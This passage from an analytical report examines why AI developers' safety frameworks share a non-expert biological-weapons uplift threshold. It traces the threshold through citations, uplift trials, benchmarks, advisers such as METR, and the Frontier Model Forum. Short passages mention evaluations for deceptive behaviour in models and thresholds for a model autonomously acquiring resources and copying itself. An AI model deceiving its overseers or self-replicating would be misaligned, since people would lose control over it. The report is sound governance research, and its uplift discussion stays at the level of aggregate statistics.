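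Anthropic published the first framework, but other developers set an explicit non-expert threshold before it did, which also makes it harder to argue that they copied Anthropic. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined dangerous misuse as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, and the definition did not mention the attacker's skill. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 both mentioned it.

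Shared wording is a poor guide to shared thresholds. Microsoft and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy both mention "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", but Microsoft has a cyber threshold and Anthropic had not settled on one. Microsoft took its description of fully automated AI research almost word for word from Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, but by late 2025 Google DeepMind had replaced its own version with a test of whether a model could do the work of any of its research teams. Developers agree most about biology, although their wording overlaps least there.

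Copying from published documents therefore explains some of the frameworks' procedures and probably Microsoft's scale, but it doesn't explain why eight companies chose the non-expert. An idea worded eight different ways could have spread through conversations, advisers or studies, which don't necessarily produce matching sentences. It could also be simple enough that several companies thought of it independently.

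## How to trace biological thresholds to their evidence

Eight developers have a non-expert threshold, and each words it differently. If they didn't copy the idea from one another's text, they may have taken it from studies they had all read. A regulator can test this by following the developers' citations back to the original research and checking whether it existed when they wrote their thresholds. The citations lead to only one controlled experiment by an outside body, which found no significant effect. The rest of the evidence consists of arguments, expert opinion and the developers' own tests.

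### Following the citations

None of the eight threshold wordings cites a study, though some of the companies explain in general terms how they reached them. In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Meta starts from threat scenarios. OpenAI writes a threat model for each danger, and an internal safety group approves it. Magic planned to develop detailed tests later, "based on input from relevant experts". All four companies reasoned about how an attack might happen, which doesn't require an experiment.

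The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2025 leads further. Most of its twelve footnotes refer to members' own frameworks, but one lists three outside works:

- Sandbrink's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023), an argument about how different kinds of AI tool change the danger
- an article by Bloomfield and colleagues in *Science* (2024) on governing AI models in biology
- *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), an experiment by RAND, an American research institute.

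The Forum cites these as "similar discussions" and doesn't claim that its members derived the threshold from them. It credits the consensus to discussions with experts from universities, industry and government. METR also lists RAND, and adds assessments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Of the six distinct sources in the two lists, four tested models, but three of those four are developers with their own thresholds.

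Sandbrink's argument fits the thresholds best. As Anterola and colleagues summarise it, language models mainly lower barriers of knowledge, while specialised biological design tools affect the design of the biological agents themselves. This suggests two worries, that many more people could make a known weapon and that a few experts could make a worse one. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, divide their biological thresholds similarly. Sandbrink's paper appeared in June 2023, three months before the first framework, so any of the developers could have read it before setting their thresholds. Bloomfield and colleagues' article came out in August 2024, too late to have prompted OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's thresholds.

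Another work from June 2023, by Soice and colleagues, described a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that could help with both research and weapons. The exercise had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, so it couldn't show that the students learned more than they would have from a search engine. But it gave people worried about AI and biology a concrete threat to consider, a non-expert with a chatbot.

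### What the trials found

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary sources, usually the internet. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024.

RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, either with the internet alone or with a language model as well. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

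OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's assessments as qualitative and without control groups, but this one scored answers numerically and had control groups.

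Anthropic's 2025 trials were more worrying. Novices drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and Gupta and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 improved the plans by a factor of 2.53. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model stricter safeguards. They also warn that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, of perhaps eight to ten people. Anterola and colleagues report a lower factor of 1.82 for the same model, but it seems to come from a separate series of trials with experts, so it bears more on the threshold for experts than on the one for novices. In that series the factor rose to 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell whether those changes are real.

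All of these trials tested plans or written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials to model the skills needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

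Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant among all participants. That group also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

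That interval includes both no effect and a doubling. The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than Hong and colleagues expected when they planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the models were no help.

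The models' mistakes may also have reduced the measured uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One laboratory task began with choices that participants could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 succeeded at the task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. The new analysis found that only 29 had started the laboratory work with a plan that could have succeeded, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

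Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation and got almost the opposite result. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight problem sets, so the estimate depends heavily on a few individuals. Still, the difference from Hong and colleagues' result is too large to ignore. Because the models were similar, the results probably differ because answering a question about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

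Amazon has since run the largest trial. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, about 140 of them for biology. They first turned the usual threshold wording into rules:

- A non-expert in biology has passed at least one relevant college course but hasn't finished a degree in the subject.
- The attack must aim to cause at least 100 casualties.
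- Uplift is "material" only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the scale that experts use to grade the plans.
- The model must improve both plans that people write from scratch and plans that they revise.

Under these rules, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Yet experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological plans they assessed for it, well above the 10% that Gupta and colleagues had set as a warning. Amazon's threshold requires both expert-level instruction and material uplift, and this model seems to have provided only the instruction. The rules for uplift are also strict enough to exclude a model that reliably improved plans by 9% of the scale, or one that helped people start a plan but not revise it.

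Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) added a small trial with a different baseline. Reflection, an American developer, compared novices who used its new model, Beam, with novices who used Kimi K3, a model already available from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The result was not statistically significant. Even a precise result of zero would show only that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, and Kimi K3 is a looser baseline than most developers' thresholds use.

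| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 teams | Planned an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Wrote answers to questions | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Very small groups of novices | Planned how to acquire a weapon | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4 |
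| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% success with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Solved problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 non-experts, about 140 in biology | Planned an attack | No material uplift |
| Reflection, November 2026 | Small group of novices | Planned how to reconstruct a virus | No significant difference from another model |

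*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reaches a similar overall judgement. It finds limited evidence from controlled studies that general-purpose models substantially increase dangerous capability beyond what the internet already allows. It reports larger effects on digital analysis than on physical work.

### Shared question sets

Trials are slow, so developers rely more on question sets, or benchmarks, which they can give to every new model. METR (2026) puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million, less than its estimate for one of the best-known question sets. Time is the bigger obstacle, since companies may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and they launched four new frontier models during the trial.

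| Question set | What it tests | Published | Developers that report results |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | March 2024 | xAI |
| LAB-Bench | Practical tasks in biological research | July 2024 | Anthropic; OpenAI (its own version of one part, ProtocolQA) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting of laboratory work with viruses | April 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |

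The table gives only examples, but it shows that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, drew on some of the same test questions. By then benchmarks had become much less useful for ruling out danger. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. When two companies' models both pass the same test, the results give a regulator less than two independent warnings.

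These benchmarks also share a weakness: a high score may not mean that a model is much help in a laboratory. The contrast between the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues suggests this. Researchers are still trying to measure the gap, and UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a grant for that purpose. If the benchmarks overstate the danger, every developer that relies on them will tend to make the same mistake.

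OpenAI's newer tests are harder for others to share. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which a model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, and another in which it must invent new methods in computational biology. Both are internal to OpenAI. They also test the abilities of a good researcher, so they are less relevant to whether a model helps a novice.

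### The thresholds came before most of the evidence

OpenAI published its first threshold for people with little skill in December 2023, before any trial or question set in the two tables. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Anthropic added people with basic scientific training to its threshold in October 2024. By the end of February 2025, at least seven of the eight developers had a threshold for non-experts. The main public trials available to them were RAND's and OpenAI's, and neither had found a significant effect.

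It is therefore hard to argue that trial results persuaded the developers to adopt the threshold. In at least two cases, the threshold seems to have shaped the trial. The students in OpenAI's trial fit the example of basic training given in the framework it had published six weeks earlier, which was an introductory biology course. OpenAI must have planned the trial before it knew the results, so it had presumably already decided which people it was worried about. Amazon published its threshold in February 2025, and its staff then built a trial to test for it.

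In OpenAI's trial, the biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', although neither gain was significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If developers had taken their thresholds from these early findings, they might have agreed first on a threshold for experts, but they agree most about novices.

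Developers agree much less about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, even though there is more data on cyberattacks. Companies and governments record software flaws and security breaches, and researchers can let models attack test networks. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no comparable records of how often people attempt sophisticated attacks, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. If shared data produced agreement, developers should agree more about cyberattacks. Plentiful data can support several reasonable thresholds, so this comparison isn't decisive, but it makes shared data an unlikely explanation for the agreement in biology.

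Developers may have had evidence that they didn't publish. Several of them tested their own models privately, and they could have shared the results with one another. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But the models they tested privately in 2023 were probably not far ahead of those in the two public trials of January 2024, so it would be surprising if the private tests had found large effects that neither public trial found.

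The developers more likely shared a threat model. It assumes that a few of the many people without scientific training want to kill on a large scale, that they are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, and that an AI model can supply that knowledge better than a search engine can. Experts could find each assumption plausible without running a trial, and they could have taken the idea from Sandbrink, from Soice and colleagues, or from one another.

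Some steps have better support than others. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models supply knowledge better than the internet does. It is less clear whether knowledge is the main obstacle, because nearly everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial failed, with or without a model. Many people conclude that the need for hands-on skill protects us, but *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy.

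### Where the line lies and whether a model has crossed it

A developer could fairly reply that a threshold describes a future danger, so it needs no proof that today's models pose it. An engineer can decide what load would make a bridge unsafe before any lorry that heavy exists. METR (2026) argues that safeguards can take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows the need for them.

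This reply is right, so the early trials are not evidence against the non-expert threshold. They tested whether the models of 2023 had crossed it, and a threshold can be set correctly even if those models fell short of it. For the same reason, Google DeepMind and Anthropic weren't ignoring the evidence when they kept their lower biological thresholds in April 2026, two months after Hong and colleagues published.

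But the reply also means that the trials can give the threshold little support. A trial that found enormous uplift would show that a model was dangerous, but not that "significant" help to a novice was the right point at which to act. To set the threshold, a developer needs to know how much a given amount of uplift would raise the risk of a catastrophe, and how much extra risk is tolerable.

There is a little evidence on the first of these. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Suppose that the risk rises in a straight line from no increase at no uplift to a doubling at fivefold uplift. An uplift factor of *u* would then raise the likelihood by

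(*u* − 1) / 4

Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 would mean an increase of about 10%. A factor of two, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign, would mean 25%. Both figures assume a straight-line relationship, and Anthropic scores written plans, whereas Hong and colleagues count completed tasks. Even with a perfect formula, someone would have to decide whether an extra 10% or 25% was intolerable, because a trial can't settle that.

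Biological thresholds therefore depend mostly on expert judgement, and Hong and colleagues' trial gave a rare chance to check it. Before the results came out, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters clearly overestimated how well novices would do. They may have been less wrong about how much the models would help, since their forecast implies that a model makes success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

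After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of the wider biological risk moved notably closer together. Because they saw both at once, nobody can tell how much of that change came from the trial's results.

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is not much easier. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two biological thresholds. Anthropic expected to revise the wording. If it and other developers do rewrite their thresholds, they will have much more shared evidence to draw on than they had in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial, and staff from six developers helped design and run it. A new threshold that cited the trial's results would be the first good example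 of one based on shared evidence, although six companies citing the same trial would still be relying on one experiment.

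## How to trace shared evaluators, contractors and advisers

If developers took their biological thresholds from a common threat model, someone may have carried it between companies. Outside advisers are obvious candidates because several developers use the same few. There is good evidence that advisers shaped the methods and safeguards in some frameworks, but little that any of them chose the non-expert threshold.

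### Mapping the outside bodies

The best places to look are a framework's acknowledgements, the press release announcing it, advisers' lists of partners, and system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model. Testing should be distinguished from advice, because an organisation that commented on a draft may have helped set a threshold, while one that only tested a finished model against an existing threshold did not.

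In the table, "tests" means the body tested the developer's models or helped build tests for them, and "advice" means it advised on the framework. A dash means only that no tie is well documented.

| Developer | METR | SaferAI | SecureBio | Gryphon Scientific (Deloitte) | Apollo Research | Irregular | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | – | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
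| OpenAI | Tests | – | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Google DeepMind | Both | – | – | – | Tests | – | Tests | – |
| Amazon | Tests | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | Tests | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| G42 | Advice | Advice | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | Tests | – | – | – | – | – |

Most entries outside the METR and SaferAI columns come from system cards. Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, worked on cyber tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI with its January 2024 trial. Deloitte bought Gryphon that year and later worked on biological tests for Anthropic. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. SecureBio helped create the Virology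 Capabilities Test, which Anthropic and OpenAI use, and worked with xAI on a private set of questions.

Nearly every entry is for tests. Of the eight developers with a non-expert threshold, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and G42 have credited METR or SaferAI with help on a framework. Microsoft thanked experts without naming them.

The bodies in the table also have ties to one another. METR receives funding from the UK institute, belongs to a consortium run by the US institute and gives the European AI Office technical help under contract. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind safety frameworks, became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. If METR and a government institute both approve of a threshold, a regulator should not treat their judgments as entirely independent.

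Some of the testing was also limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to inform release decisions.

### How advice makes thresholds alike

An adviser can supply the threat model behind a threshold. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy, gave two examples of dangerous capabilities. One was a language model that makes biological expertise widely available, perhaps by guiding would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols. METR cited Sandbrink's paper for this example. OpenAI published its threshold for people with little skill less than three months later, so METR may have helped spread Sandbrink's argument, although OpenAI's staff could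 have read the paper directly.

METR's other example, "autonomous replication and adaptation", is easier to trace. This was METR's own name for a model acquiring resources, copying itself and adapting to new obstacles, which METR specialised in testing for. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had one for a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself. Several companies had already promised the White House that they would test for self-replication, so the concern need not have come from METR. But Magic's policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both use METR's full phrase, which probably came from METR, either directly or through another document.

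By December 2025, Magic was the only developer in METR's comparison that still had a threshold for autonomous replication. OpenAI had made it a subject for research, and G42, which METR had advised, listed autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. Several early frameworks included thresholds in METR's speciality, but most later dropped them. The non-expert threshold lies outside that speciality, yet it spread and remained in use, so something other than METR's influence must have helped to keep it in the frameworks.

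An adviser can also supply the test used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached the autonomy threshold if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks. Anthropic consulted Christiano and METR when developing the evaluations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, later wrote that METR had "helped draft" the method for getting the best performance out of the model. The method allowed about $1,000 of computing per task and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time.

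Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, succeeding one time in ten on five of them and never on the rest. Its overall success rate is 5%, but it passes half the tasks and so reaches the threshold. If a pass required success half the time, the same model would pass none. The adviser's technical choices therefore determined where this threshold sits as much as its wording did. The effect of xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions similarly depends heavily on which questions xAI and SecureBio chose to restrict.

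Finally, an adviser can give one client the advice it gave another. METR's 2023 proposal listed five components of a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) and offered sample language for each. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may say publicly that a named company's policy lacks a component that METR recommends, which suggests that METR recommends much the same components to everyone. METR restricts information about sensitive projects even among its own staff, but shares its methods and test tasks more widely. A new client could therefore benefit from a method that METR developed with an earlier client, without learning that client's secrets. An adviser that thinks its advice is good should repeat it. But if three companies follow it, a regulator learns only what one adviser thinks and that three companies found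 it acceptable.

### G42's framework and its two advisers

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its framework on 6 February 2025 and says it built it "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In its press release, G42 (2025) credits the two with helping to shape "the governance and risk mitigation strategies", but does not credit them with the thresholds. The table compares parts of the framework with similar passages in other documents.

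| Part of G42's framework | Similar passage elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Help for someone with "only introductory biology experience" | OpenAI, 2023: an introductory biology course as the example of basic training |
| Help in designing novel, more damaging biological weapons | Google DeepMind, 2024: help for experts developing novel threats |
| Automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" | Google DeepMind, 2024: fully automated attacks on poorly defended organisations |
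| Four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security | Google DeepMind, 2024: four levels of deployment safeguards and five of security |
| Restrict deployment if deployment safeguards fall short, and pause development if security does | METR, 2023: the same two rules |
| Presume a model is safe if it does worse than an outside model known to be below the threshold | METR's template: compare a model with one that somebody has already tested |
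| Outside review every year | METR's template: outside audit every year |

G42's thresholds most resemble those of other developers, while its rules for applying them most resemble METR's proposals, which fits the press release. The rule about outside models is the best sign of METR's influence, because it is an unusual shortcut that mainly helps companies behind the frontier, the kind METR wrote its template for. But it isn't clear whether METR's template or G42's document came first, so METR could conceivably have taken the shortcut from G42.

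The rules on restricting deployment and pausing development are weaker evidence. A stolen model is dangerous even if its developer never releases it, so anyone who thinks about theft is likely to connect poor security with a pause in development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar rules before G42 did. G42 could also have taken its two sets of safeguard levels from Google DeepMind's public framework or from METR, which had advised Google DeepMind.

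An oddity in G42's framework might help to settle where its wording came from. The third security level should withstand state-backed attempts to steal a model's weights "or key algorithmic secrets", but the fourth and highest level mentions only state-backed attempts to steal the weights. Read literally, the highest level is no stricter than the one below. If METR's sample language or another client's framework had the same slip, that would be strong evidence of a common source. SaferAI's contribution is harder to identify, because none of these passages is distinctively SaferAI's.

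### RAND's scale for security

A research report can influence companies in much the same way as an adviser, even if its authors never speak to them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), grades security by the attackers it should stop. As METR summarises the levels in its template, Level 3 protects against most malicious actors and insiders, Level 4 against standard operations by the leading cyber organisations, and Level 5 against those organisations' top-priority operations. Dan Lahav, one of the report's six authors, also co-founded Irregular, a company that tests models.

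The scale spread quickly. Google DeepMind matched four of the five security levels in its first framework to RAND's. Magic promised measures based on the RAND report's recommendations. In the passages METR quotes, Microsoft doesn't mention RAND but says its security for high-risk models should stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". METR's template uses similar wording, "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats", for a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

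Developers can use the same scale and still choose different security levels. METR's template suggests roughly RAND's Level 3 for chemical and biological weapons and Level 5 for automated AI research. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends Level 2 for its weapons threshold and Level 4 for full automation of AI research, on a scale that Google DeepMind calls "in line with the RAND framework". If those are RAND's levels, both recommendations are one level below METR's. But in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, Level 2 meant roughly RAND's Level 3 to 4, and Level 4 meant RAND's Level 5. If the company still uses that numbering, its recommendations are at least as strict as the template's.

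RAND's report therefore explains why developers describe security in similar terms. It doesn't explain the non-expert threshold, because it covers how hard a model should be to steal, not when the model becomes dangerous.

### Did the advice cause the agreement?

Six of the twelve developers with frameworks have a known tie to METR, and all six have a non-expert threshold. Of the other six, only Magic and Microsoft have such a threshold. This pattern suggests that METR may have spread the threshold, but it does not prove it.

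But developers choose their advisers and may prefer those who already agree with them, so an adviser can appear influential without having changed anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten developers already want a non-expert threshold and that the adviser doesn't affect what any of the ten decide. If five of those six hire the adviser, and only one of the other four does, then 83% of its clients will have a non-expert threshold, compared with 25% of the other developers.

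This objection is quite plausible for METR, which designed its proposal as a first step for "safety-concerned labs". Its ties to OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also involve testing, and evaluators want to test the most capable models, whose developers have the most reason to worry about biological weapons. But a shared outlook better explains why developers worry about the same risks than why they choose the same details. Fear of autonomous AI wouldn't by itself lead two people to choose a 10% pass mark. Selection could therefore explain most of the agreement about novices, while advice still explains much of the agreement about methods.

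Drafts from before and after the advice would be the best evidence of its influence. If a developer's draft already had a non-expert threshold before anyone at METR saw it, METR did not cause it. The advice a developer rejected would be almost as useful, because it would show where the two disagreed and who gave way. There is a precedent for publishing such records. In October 2025, METR released its recommendations on how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model with openly available weights, along with what OpenAI did in response. Regulators could remove the selection problem from future cases by assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

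Confidentiality currently hides most of this evidence. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers, its policy work and its access to unreleased models. Staff refer to these models by codenames, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which company is involved. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because outsiders could use such denials to infer what it does have access to. The absence of a known tie between METR and Microsoft is therefore very weak evidence that they never spoke.

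Some thresholds are also confidential. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic keeps a list of the specific weapons capabilities it is concerned about and shares it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Those organisations can compare Anthropic's detailed threshold with another developer's, but the public can't.

### One body in four roles

METR proposed this kind of policy, advised companies that adopted it, tested their models and then compared their frameworks. It also publishes templates. Its 2023 proposal predicted that third parties would improve companies' policies by comparing them. METR's leading figures also advocated for the idea. Christiano, for example, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he had spent time refining and promoting it.

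METR has taken steps to limit the conflict of interest. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them, and it has a policy for disclosing conflicts in its assessments. METR says including a framework in its index is not an endorsement. Barnes has invited critics to argue that Anthropic's tests were too far apart or failed to capture the right capabilities. In 2023 few other organisations had enough expertise to do the work, so keeping the roles separate might have left some of them unfilled.

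The overlap still matters when METR judges something it helped to make. Christiano thought it more than 90% likely that Anthropic's autonomy threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and Barnes broadly agreed, but Anthropic had consulted both Christiano and METR on the test for that threshold. The three developers that credit METR's advice have all nine elements in METR's comparison, while the other nine developers have 77% of them on average. METR may have helped the three write more complete frameworks, or it may simply count the elements it recommends. SaferAI has a similar but smaller conflict because it advised G42, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades G42 and its peers on criteria adapted from a scheme by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues.

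## How to test for coordination through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can share ideas directly as well as through advisers, and since 2023 six of them have had an organisation for doing so, the Frontier Model Forum. The public record suggests that the Forum had little to do with the origin of the non-expert threshold. It may have had more influence on how its later members laid out their frameworks, and it has certainly influenced how people describe the agreement between developers' thresholds.

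### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, eight weeks before Anthropic published the first safety framework. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that the Forum would play a vital role in "coordinating best practices". The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* dates Amazon and Meta's entry to 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. No other company had joined by June 2026, when the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave Congress the testimony in the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

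Members fund the Forum and supply its board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires them to publish guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, take part in workshops and commit to at least three years of funding. The Forum has workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum published its first brief on frameworks, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, on 8 November 2024. The brief recorded a "preliminary consensus among member firms" on five parts a framework should have: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, safeguards and governance. The Forum drew these from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and hoped that other companies would use them as a starting point. The brief gave no wording for a biological threshold. It suggested, as an example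 of a testing schedule, a new assessment at every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used fourfold and sixfold increases in effective compute, so the Forum replaced compute with capabilities, much as Naver replaced it with performance. Evidently, even people who knew the original documents well could make this mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum's next brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, appeared on 7 February 2025. It compared thresholds based on computing power, estimated risk, capabilities and outcomes, and called capability thresholds an effective compromise, but it didn't propose a common level. It also discussed the outcome-based approach that Meta had published four days earlier, so either the Forum's staff had seen Meta's work in advance or they wrote that paragraph quickly.

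The biosafety brief followed in May. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) added advanced autonomous behaviour to the dangers on which consensus was emerging. Seven months earlier, the Forum had seen no broad consensus beyond weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon and Microsoft had published frameworks covering automated AI research in the meantime, so the Forum seems to have followed its members on this point.

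| Date | At the Forum | Biological thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Four companies found it | – |
| September 2023 | – | Anthropic's doesn't mention the attacker's skill |
| December 2023 | – | OpenAI's covers people with little skill |
| May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join | Google DeepMind's covers non-experts |
| July 2024 | – | Magic's covers non-experts |
| October 2024 | – | Anthropic adds people with basic scientific training |
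| November 2024 | Brief on components | – |
| February 2025 | Brief on types of threshold | Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft publish theirs |
| March 2025 | Information-sharing agreement | – |
| May 2025 | Brief on biosafety thresholds | – |

### Timing

The biosafety brief cannot have caused the similarity it describes, because all six members had already published their thresholds when it appeared. The formal agreement to share information also came too late. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the members had signed it by 28 March 2025, and the last member to publish a first framework had done so the month before.

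Members could have talked privately before the agreement. The Forum is older than any of the frameworks, and it spent the year before the agreement working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could safely share. But if the four founders had settled on a non-expert threshold in 2023, Anthropic would probably have used it that September, or soon after OpenAI did in December, rather than in October 2024. The Forum had also barely begun operating when OpenAI published, having announced its first director less than eight weeks before.

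A shared deadline may explain the more suspicious timing in February 2025, when three Forum members published their safety frameworks within days of one another. All three had agreed to publish by the Paris summit. So had G42 and xAI, which weren't members and published in the same few days.

The brief on components is more likely to have influenced companies' frameworks. It came out three months before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs, which would have given them time to use it. By METR's count, those three frameworks contain 26 of a possible 27 common elements. But the Forum matched each of the brief's five parts to paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, which all three companies had already signed. The brief may have helped them interpret those commitments without adding much to them.

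### Membership

Magic was not a member of the Forum, yet it published a non-expert threshold in July 2024, before four of the Forum's six members did. G42, another non-member, published one in February 2025. A developer therefore didn't need to be a member to adopt such a threshold. The members could still have coordinated, because Magic could have read OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and copied a threshold that those two had discussed in private.

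All six Forum members have the threshold, compared with two of the six non-members that have frameworks. If the eight thresholds were distributed at random among the twelve developers, all six members would have one in 15 of the 495 possible arrangements, or 3%. Members' frameworks also contain more of METR's common elements, at 98% compared with 67% for non-members.

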